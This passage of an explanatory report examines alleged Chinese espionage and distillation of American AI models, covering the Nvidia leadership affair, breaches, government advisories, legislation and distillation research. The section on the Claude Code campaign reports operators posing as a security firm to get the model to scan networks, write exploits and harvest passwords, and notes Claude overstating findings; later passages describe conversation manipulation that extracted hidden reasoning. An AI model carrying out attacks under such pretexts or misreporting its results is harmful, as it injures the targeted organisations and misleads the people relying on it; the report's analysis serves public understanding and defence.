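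The board's finding was also narrower than it sounded. Citing input from senior US officials, it said that Jensen Huang's reinstatement "poses no national security risk", but it did not say that Alice Huang had no ties to Chinese intelligence. The board's statement, quoted at length in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang* (Tsai, 2026), mentioned reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort and said that a committee of independent directors would keep investigating. President Trump said that the government had no reason to think Huang's return was a risk and, citing the attorney general, that it had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. Both statements could be true even if the ministry had targeted Huang, since a target of espionage has not necessarily done anything wrong.

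Almost everyone who spoke about the affair had something at stake. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. Trump, who said he had persuaded the board, owned between $11 million and $55 million of the stock, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). A White House spokesperson said outside institutions manage his investments and he cannot influence them. Lawmakers who objected to the reinstatement were also urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, a bill against the diversion of exported chips. Tsai, a software developer and blogger, suspected that China hawks in government and rival AI companies had wanted Huang gone, but offered no proof. He also noticed a more serious problem for the coverage, which is that some sources had disputed reporters' accounts of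 what they said.

### Breaches with no known link to China

Two of the best-known losses at American AI companies have no established connection to the Chinese state. In July 2024, the New York Times first reported that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not announce the breach or inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

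OpenAI made that judgement itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at the company, warned its board in a memo that it was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. The breach supports his view that OpenAI was vulnerable, but it is not evidence that China exploited the weakness.

Criminals may have been behind the 2026 breach of the data supplier Mercor. TechCrunch reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have the stolen material. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. Extortionists could sell such data to a Chinese developer, but nobody has publicly shown that they did. Counting the OpenAI and Mercor breaches as Chinese espionage would confuse opportunities for China with Chinese operations.

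### The hacking campaign run with Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations around the world. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims.

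The operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude one small task at a time. They told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then scanned networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

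Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but it did not publish its evidence. Security researchers normally attribute an attack by comparing the attackers' servers, software, working hours and targets with those of known groups. They also publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints left by the attacker, so that others can look for the same intruder. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had released none. Others doubted that Claude had acted as independently as the company said, since the hackers relied on ordinary, widely available tools.

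These objections weaken the attribution and the 80–90% estimate more than they weaken the claim that the campaign took place. Anthropic could see the operators' conversations with Claude on its own platform, which are direct evidence of what they asked the model to do but not of who employed them. The company competes with Chinese developers and has argued for tighter chip controls, so it has commercial and political interests in the matter. But it was also admitting that hackers had misused its product. Since Anthropic did not name the targets, outsiders cannot tell whether any of the technology companies were American or lost AI secrets.

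### How much outsiders can check

Intelligence agencies have good reason to withhold evidence. If they published an intercepted message, China would learn which channel they were monitoring, and a human source might be arrested. But secrecy also makes mistakes and exaggeration harder to detect. Officials who leak a conclusion can leave out the doubts that came with it. This may be why Alice Huang was reported as recruited, although it emerged within weeks that the agencies were still debating this.

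Repeated coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. When newspapers in India, South Korea and Taiwan summarise the same American report, their articles all rest on one investigation. Reporters add new evidence when they find their own sources or documents, as the Times did with the corporate filings.

China has rejected the espionage allegations in the Huang affair as "pure fabrication". Beijing would probably deny an operation whether or not it existed, so the denial is about as uninformative as an anonymous accusation.

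The grades below rate how much an outsider can verify, which is not the same as how likely a claim is to be true.

| Claim | Evidence made public | How much outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese military units sought Nvidia chips | About 500 procurement records | Most of it, except whether the chips arrived |
| The Ministry of State Security works against export controls | Chen's article in *Qiushi* | The stated aim, but not the methods |
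| State money reached companies tied to Alice Huang's family or associates | Corporate filings and a confidential analysis | Part of it |
| A Chinese state group used Claude for hacking | Anthropic's description of the campaign | A little about the method, almost nothing about the attribution |
| A hacker entered OpenAI's messaging system | Press report based on insiders | Little, and nothing about who the hacker was |
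| A ministry working group helps smuggle chips | Anonymous officials from several countries | Almost nothing |
| Alice Huang had contact with the ministry | Anonymous officials; the CIA director's remarks on intelligence links | Almost nothing |
| The ministry recruited Alice Huang | Anonymous officials, who disagree | Almost nothing |

The claims that are easiest for outsiders to check are about attempts to buy chips, so they are weak evidence that spies are widespread inside American technology firms. Even Alice Huang worked for one of Nvidia's customers, not for Nvidia.

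Some of the evidence may still become public. The Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, and other lawmakers want to subpoena its directors. The Justice Department's investigation of Megaspeed could lead to charges, and prosecutors would then have to show a court at least some of what officials have so far told only reporters.

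## Company and government records of distillation by Chinese firms

Most of the public evidence that Chinese firms distil American models comes from the records American AI companies keep of customers' questions, their models' answers and account details. These records are more direct evidence than the anonymous intelligence behind most espionage stories. But the companies have published totals and descriptions rather than the records themselves, and the records don't show what customers did with the answers.

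### What a provider can see

With each request, a provider receives the prompt, the account that sent it and the network address it came from. The provider also knows how the account's owner pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company uses this information to support an accusation.

Investigators work out which accounts belong together and examine their prompts. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, which suggested that one operator was spreading its traffic over many accounts. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that once, but when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed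 at one narrow skill, Anthropic concludes that someone is collecting training data. Companies that process documents in bulk also send repetitive prompts, so investigators also consider whether the prompts seek material that is useful for training, such as worked-out reasoning.

Identifying the firm behind an account is difficult because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic said it had identified the firms with "high confidence" from network addresses, request metadata (technical details that accompany a message), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence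 available to everyone concerned, but the post contains only totals and one approximate prompt, with no logs that would let outsiders check the link between an account and a firm.

### The accusations of February 2026

DeepSeek was the first Chinese firm suspected of distillation. Its model unsettled American markets in early 2025 because it could compete with the leading models at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models (Michigan Public, 2026).

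On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, and "obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences. It added that Chinese AI companies and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building a competitor. This does not prove that the universities were distilling, because research that would help a distiller may have another purpose.

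The same day, Google published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model. According to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026), the prompts were in various languages other than English, and Google called the actors behind such prompts "commercially motivated", which does not indicate their country.

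On 23 February, Anthropic disclosed that it had linked 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges, or nearly four-fifths, to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

DeepSeek's prompts covered a wide range of reasoning tasks. Some asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a model by scoring its attempts. Others asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts that sent the prompts to individual researchers at DeepSeek.

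Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills an AI agent needs to operate a computer. It used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognise. Anthropic said that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The MiniMax campaign is the best evidence of intent. MiniMax concentrated on coding by AI agents and their use of software tools. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so it could compare the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary users also switch to better models, so this switch is stronger evidence alongside the repetitive prompts and the timing than on its own.

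### Later accusations against Alibaba and Moonshot

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 28.8 million interactions over six weeks, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. That is more than the three February campaigns combined. Piyush Sharma, who runs a cybersecurity company, told Johnson that with such a volume "the goal was clearly replication". But spread evenly, the total comes to about 27 interactions per account per day, which a programmer who uses Claude at work could easily reach. Investigators need to know the content of the prompts to distinguish distillation from heavy everyday use.

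On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. He described an internal platform that let the company switch quickly between different ways of reaching American models, but did not explain how the government knew about it. Anthropic had released Fable only recently, so Moonshot could probably use Fable's answers only in the later stages of K3's training. Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment. It says on its website that K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol but outperforms the other models it tested.

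OpenAI published its next disclosure, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. The operators wanted protected reasoning, the working that a model produces on the way to an answer and that OpenAI hides from customers. They manipulated conversations so that the model reproduced the hidden text, without breaking the company's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) pointed out that the company offered no hard evidence. The earliest activity OpenAI saw was in the first week of July, and Moonshot had announced K3 by 22 July, so this campaign can explain little of that model's ability.

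By November OpenAI was banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and at times tens of thousands, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. When OpenAI identifies one account in a network, it bans the others too. An ordinary customer of the same reseller could also lose access, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how many accounts AI developers control.

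### The White House memorandum and the joint advisory

The White House had taken up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum from Kratsios to the heads of federal departments and agencies. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The campaigns used coordinated proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*.

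Kratsios promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate and work with them on defences. He committed the administration only to "explore a range of measures" on penalties, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes. Trump was due in Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That trip may help explain the cautious wording.

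The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* treated this as an escalation because American officials were now accusing particular companies. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may have added a government's authority but no new evidence.

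The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory (AA26-251A) that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accused six firms of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

| Firm, with the models it allegedly improved | American models it allegedly distilled | Period |
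|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of GPT, and Grok 4 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok Code Fast-1 | Since mid-2025 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Late 2025 |
| MiniMax (M2) | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, three versions of Gemini | Late 2025 |
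| StepFun (Step 4) | Four versions of Claude and five of the GPT-5 series | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these firms' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They described firms that send requests through cloud platforms, resellers and services that strip out identifying details. When a provider blocks one route, the firm's system automatically switches to another. Some firms also check the answers for tampering by the provider.

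But an analyst can't say that distillation is the core of a model's development without knowing what else went into it. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions of words in a frontier training dataset, but they could be a large part of the smaller datasets used to teach a model to reason or write code. Before the advisory appeared, Just Security noted that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company. The agencies supplied names and dates, but the scale and sophistication of distillation don't establish how central it was to a company's models.

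They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on acquiring distilled data. The objection is fair when people treat the figure as the full cost of the model.

Some details in the advisory are wrong or puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled all twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before Anthropic had released even the oldest Claude model on the list, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later updates to its own, but the advisory's dates cannot be right. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that can be used without covert access. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana" separately, though the second name began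 as a nickname for the first. These problems don't refute the accusation, but they make the lists harder to trust.

The agencies added that MiniMax had used Claude Code to develop its own software. This got around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, but it isn't distillation, which means training a model on Claude's answers. A Chinese AI company's total "exchanges" with Claude may include both.

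The agencies' only statement about the state's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that this wording is cautious, since a government can know about a campaign without directing it. The advisory is therefore much better evidence of commercial copying than of state espionage.

### How Beijing, the companies and other critics replied

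Chinese officials have rejected the accusations each time. PC Gamer reported that the embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander". Embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and called distillation a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

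None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, so there is no detailed company defence to compare with Anthropic's numbers. Their silence isn't an admission, particularly since a firm that might face sanctions may have other reasons not to comment.

The ministry is right that the technique is neutral. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate and useful, and CyberScoop observed that companies and open-source groups commonly distil models in ordinary research. Fortune (2026) described the argument over the February accusations as one about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The main difference between the two is permission. A company need not ask anyone's consent to distil its own model or one whose licence allows it. Anthropic had refused to sell Claude to Chinese companies, so a firm that used false accounts had reason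 to know that it lacked permission.

The companies making these accusations have a commercial interest in how Washington responds. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic cited distillation in July when it urged tighter export controls. OpenAI's November statement also called for legislation and stronger controls. Ars Technica remarked that Google presented itself as both "the victim and the hero" in its self-assessment.

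Anthropic's interest matters most when it makes claims that go beyond its logs. In February it argued that people wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that export controls don't work, when the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for controls. By this reasoning, Chinese success supports the controls as much as Chinese failure would. Readers cannot tell from the logs how much that progress depends on Claude's answers, and experiments that train models on another model's outputs are better evidence.

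Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, because they trained their models largely on material that other people had put on the internet. Authors, artists and media organisations are suing them over it. This weakens the claim of theft, though it doesn't excuse the use of fake accounts. If a court decides that an American company may train on copyrighted books without permission, the company will find it hard to argue that a rival steals by training on AI answers, which copyright mostly does not protect. American companies can reply that their customers accepted terms forbidding distillation, but many of the websites these companies collected text from also had terms of use.

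Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on who owns a model's answers. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China may be content to stay six to twelve months behind American companies, spend 5–10% as much, and overtake them when their funding falters. He presented these figures as his own view of Chinese strategy. Followers in any industry save money by letting others go first, and much of what they learn is public, so Harrigan's argument explains why American companies want protection but doesn't show that all such copying is wrong.

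Anthropic also objects to illicit distillation on safety grounds, because it expects that the resulting models will usually lack the safeguards that stop people from using the original model to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. A Chinese developer could add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can try to remove those safeguards.

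### Theft, breach of contract or neither

American politicians usually call distillation theft. Mahmood, a witness before the House China committee in April, said Chinese companies and "state-backed operatives" steal American AI through methods that include distillation and ordinary espionage. The accusers make narrower claims when they describe what the firms did. Anthropic wrote that the 24,000 accounts violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the three agencies also cited violations of terms of use.

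Most of the recorded exchanges are best described as breach of contract, because they yielded only answers that any customer could get. Even a strong contract claim may be of little practical use, however, because the customer on record is often a reseller or an invented person, while the company that wanted the data is in China and may never have signed anything.

Using false identities to return after a ban is more serious, since it may violate the federal anti-hacking law. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed in September comes closest to trade secret theft, because OpenAI deliberately withholds its models' reasoning. OpenAI would still have to prove that the extracted text had value because it was secret, and that Moonshot was responsible. Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b was probably neither theft nor a breach, if Moonshot followed the licence.

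### Sanctions and bills

The harshest measure under discussion short of full financial sanctions is the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of companies to which Americans may not send controlled goods and technology without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation by mid-October 2026. Hansen was still urging such listings a month later.

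The delay is partly about trade. In June, Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that a government committee had already approved the listing of DeepSeek, but the administration had held back publication. By then, nothing had been added to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in the summer then brought a year of unresolved policy arguments to a head.

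Alibaba does face restrictions for a different reason. On 8 June the Pentagon added it, along with Baidu and Tencent, to the 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon may not contract directly with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that they produce. China answered with export and procurement restrictions on selected American companies, as Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains. China could respond similarly to any sanctions for distillation.

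The main bill is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had extracted the capabilities of American models and those who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. Those identified would go on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their property.

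The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) covers only closed-source, American-owned models, which would leave out cases like GPT-oss-20b. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill and argues that it would also close the loophole that distillation opens in chip controls. The assessments required by the bill could also be useful to people who doubt the accusations, because officials would have to report on distillation's role in each company's work, not just count its prompts.

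As of December 2026, H.R. 8283 has not become law. Congress could attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). H.R. 8283 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

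Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced a milder proposal in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The agency would first have to define a distillation attack, excluding legitimate sharing among developers. This bill has not become law either.

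American companies could help one another more without new sanctions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but share little information about distillers because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. Just Security's article proposes official guidance modelled on a 2014 policy statement about cybersecurity threats. If several providers compared their records, they could notice a campaign that looks small on each platform and check one another's attributions.

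Sanctions would burden American businesses, because cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed firms and many American companies have built products on Chinese open-weight models. In April two House committees began investigating that use of Chinese models, starting with a letter to Anysphere, an American software company. Sanctions would also do little about capabilities that have already spread, because other Chinese developers can download the accused firms' published models and learn from them without opening an account with an American company.

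## Experiments on what distillation can transfer

Researchers measure what distillation adds to a model by comparing the distilled student with its teacher and with similar models trained in other ways. Most published experiments use open-weight models far smaller than the ones Moonshot or MiniMax sell, so their results are only indirect evidence in the dispute.

### The original method

A neural network that sorts images gives every class a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all of a large network's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. A network has only a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A small network that matches these proportions learns which things look alike, which it would not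 learn from the label "BMW" alone.

A good teacher is often so confident that the probabilities of wrong answers are nearly zero and hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore divided each logit by a "temperature", T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and qᵢ is its probability. Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. Training then minimises a weighted average of two errors:

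L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, q′ is the student's probabilities at T = 1, and y is the correct label. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, which is smallest when b matches a. The first term, H(p, q), trains the student to match the teacher, and the second, H(y, q′), trains it to give the correct answer. The best results generally came from giving the second term much less weight. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on training in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² offsets this.

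On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities for each digit, it made 74. The researchers then repeated this training with every 3 removed from the small network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

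### Learning from text alone

A customer of an American AI company usually receives text, without the probabilities behind it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this rules out the original method. Outsiders instead train the student to predict the teacher's answer, one token at a time:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. At each position the student learns only from the token the teacher produced, not from the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens. With enough answers it can still approach those probabilities, but this takes more data than learning from them directly.

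Written reasoning makes up for some of this loss. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which reveals nothing about the method. A reasoning model also writes out its intermediate steps, checks and corrections, and the student can learn from all of them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reported that its R1 model used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per competition problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, produced 711.

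*The Distillation Game*, by Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, found that student models gained some ability even from training on the summaries that American companies show in place of this reasoning.

More concise reasoning isn't necessarily better for teaching. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compares two teacher models with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. The concise teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%, perhaps because it skipped steps that the smaller model needed.

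### Early experiments: style and reasoning

In 2023 many developers believed that they could cheaply copy ChatGPT by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output and models of up to 13 billion parameters (the model's weights). Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the original open models. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed their errors.

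Narrow imitation worked far better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-generated examples of one type of factual question, a student model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models, which have been through only pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), than from imitation. This result is now a poor guide to what Chinese developers can gain from distillation, because they have much stronger base models and can collect far more data than the researchers had.

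DeepSeek's experiment of January 2025 showed how much a capable base model can gain from distillation. The company trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and another copy by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 |
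|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled student reached between 87% and 97% of R1's scores, although R1 is about twenty times larger. DeepSeek had advantages that an outsider lacks, since it owned the teacher, had its full reasoning and could select the samples. Distillation also requires an existing strong teacher. DeepSeek concluded that further advances might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

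The comparison also depends on how well a developer does reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) reports that basic reinforcement learning brought the same Qwen base model to 30% on AIME, while an improved version reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek used. The distilled student still scored more than 20 points higher.

A distiller may not need many examples. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* describes a student model that learned from fewer than 920 examples and outperformed models trained by reinforcement learning alone. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), apparently an earlier version of the same study, used R1's answers to old AIME problems. R1 had solved only 85.4% of the problems, and the researchers kept its wrong answers in the training set. So few examples can't teach much new mathematics, and they probably helped the student model use what it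 had learned in pretraining.

More data still helps on harder problems. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's distilled models with students trained on only 1,000 curated examples. At 32 billion parameters, the student trained on the small set matched DeepSeek's on graduate-level science (60.1% against 59.6%) but scored far lower on the AIME math competition (36.7% against 83.3%). AIME has few problems, so scores vary between test runs, and DeepSeek reported 72.6% for its own student.

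### How well the gains hold on unfamiliar tasks

A student can match its teacher on the tasks it was trained on and still do worse elsewhere. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. A Chinese developer can use this method with its own models or open-weight ones, but not with a model that returns only text.

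They first used artificial arithmetic problems, whose difficulty they could set by the number of operations. The teacher had practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and the student learned from it on problems of the same length. The researchers measured how much of the teacher's improvement reached the student:

(student's score − starting score) / (teacher's score − starting score)

The student gained 93–96% of the improvement on problems of the practised length and 76–86% on longer ones, so most of the teacher's ability to handle longer problems transferred.

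The results were worse with real mathematics tests. Student models with 8 billion parameters reached 96–103% of their teachers' average scores on familiar tests, but on harder contests they fell 2–16% below their own starting scores. Using a larger teacher that was better at those contests did not prevent the loss. But the researchers counted a test as familiar only if all three of their specialist teachers had kept at least 97% of the original model's score on it. Tests on which training had already lowered a teacher's score by more than that were therefore classed as unfamiliar, which partly explains the decline in that group. The losses disappeared when the researchers combined better teachers with broader training data. A company that queries Claude about many subjects could also collect broader data.

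Distillation transferred individual skills more easily than the ability to combine them. One student model improved at coding and at handling long documents, but not at coding tasks that required reading a lot of material. A developer that wants an agent to work through a large software project may therefore need to train it on examples of the whole job.

Other experiments found gains outside the subject of the training. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student that practised only mathematics improved from 38.9% to 54.4% on science questions, and to 56.5% with a modified method. The small specialist model that taught it scored 51.8%, so a student can surpass its teacher. The students' starting scores may partly explain why the studies differ. The students of Wang and colleagues began at about 79% on the unfamiliar tests, so they had less room to improve and more room to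 decline. Leading Chinese models also start from a high level.

What transfers also depends on the training method. In one example from *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student model that learned from its own attempts followed the teacher's procedure without a mistake but filled in the wrong facts, such as 0135 where the table listed 8135. When the researchers trained it to reproduce what the teacher would write, it got the facts right. Training on a teacher's text works in this second way, so outsiders can use it to copy knowledge as well as procedures, as long as their prompts elicit that knowledge.

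Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly concentrated on agents. *ActionOPD* (2026) reports an experiment in which student models learned an agent's decisions without having to match the teacher's tokens. Their average score on four benchmarks not used in training rose by a useful but modest 3.3–6.9 percentage points. The method worked even when a DeepSeek model taught Qwen models, and the stronger teacher produced better students.

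A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. When Allouah and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter one, the student solved about 57% of school word problems and 15% of harder problems, while the teacher solved 87% and 62%. They also tested defences that alter the teacher's text to make it less useful for training. One defence cut the student's score on the word problems to 34%, but it also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by about five points. When training gave more weight to the most useful examples, the student's score recovered to 52%.

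### How much data 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic did not say how long the 16 million exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were. If each contained 10,000 tokens, slightly more than R1's average reasoning on competition problems, the total would be:

16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

The exchanges would amount to about 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained the base model behind R1. A better comparison is with fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on chosen examples of good answers. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an American open model, contains 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects. The exchanges would be eight times as large.

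| Assumed tokens per exchange | Total | Share of DeepSeek's pretraining data | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 711 (GPT-4o's average on contest problems) | 11 billion | 0.08% | 0.6 times |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% | 8 times |
| 25,000 (Interconnects' upper assumption) | 400 billion | 2.7% | 20 times |

Under any of these assumptions, the three companies had enough text to affect fine-tuning but far too little to replace pretraining. The NSA, CISA and the FBI wrote of "billions" of tokens across "millions" of exchanges, which fits the shorter lengths better, although the wording is imprecise.

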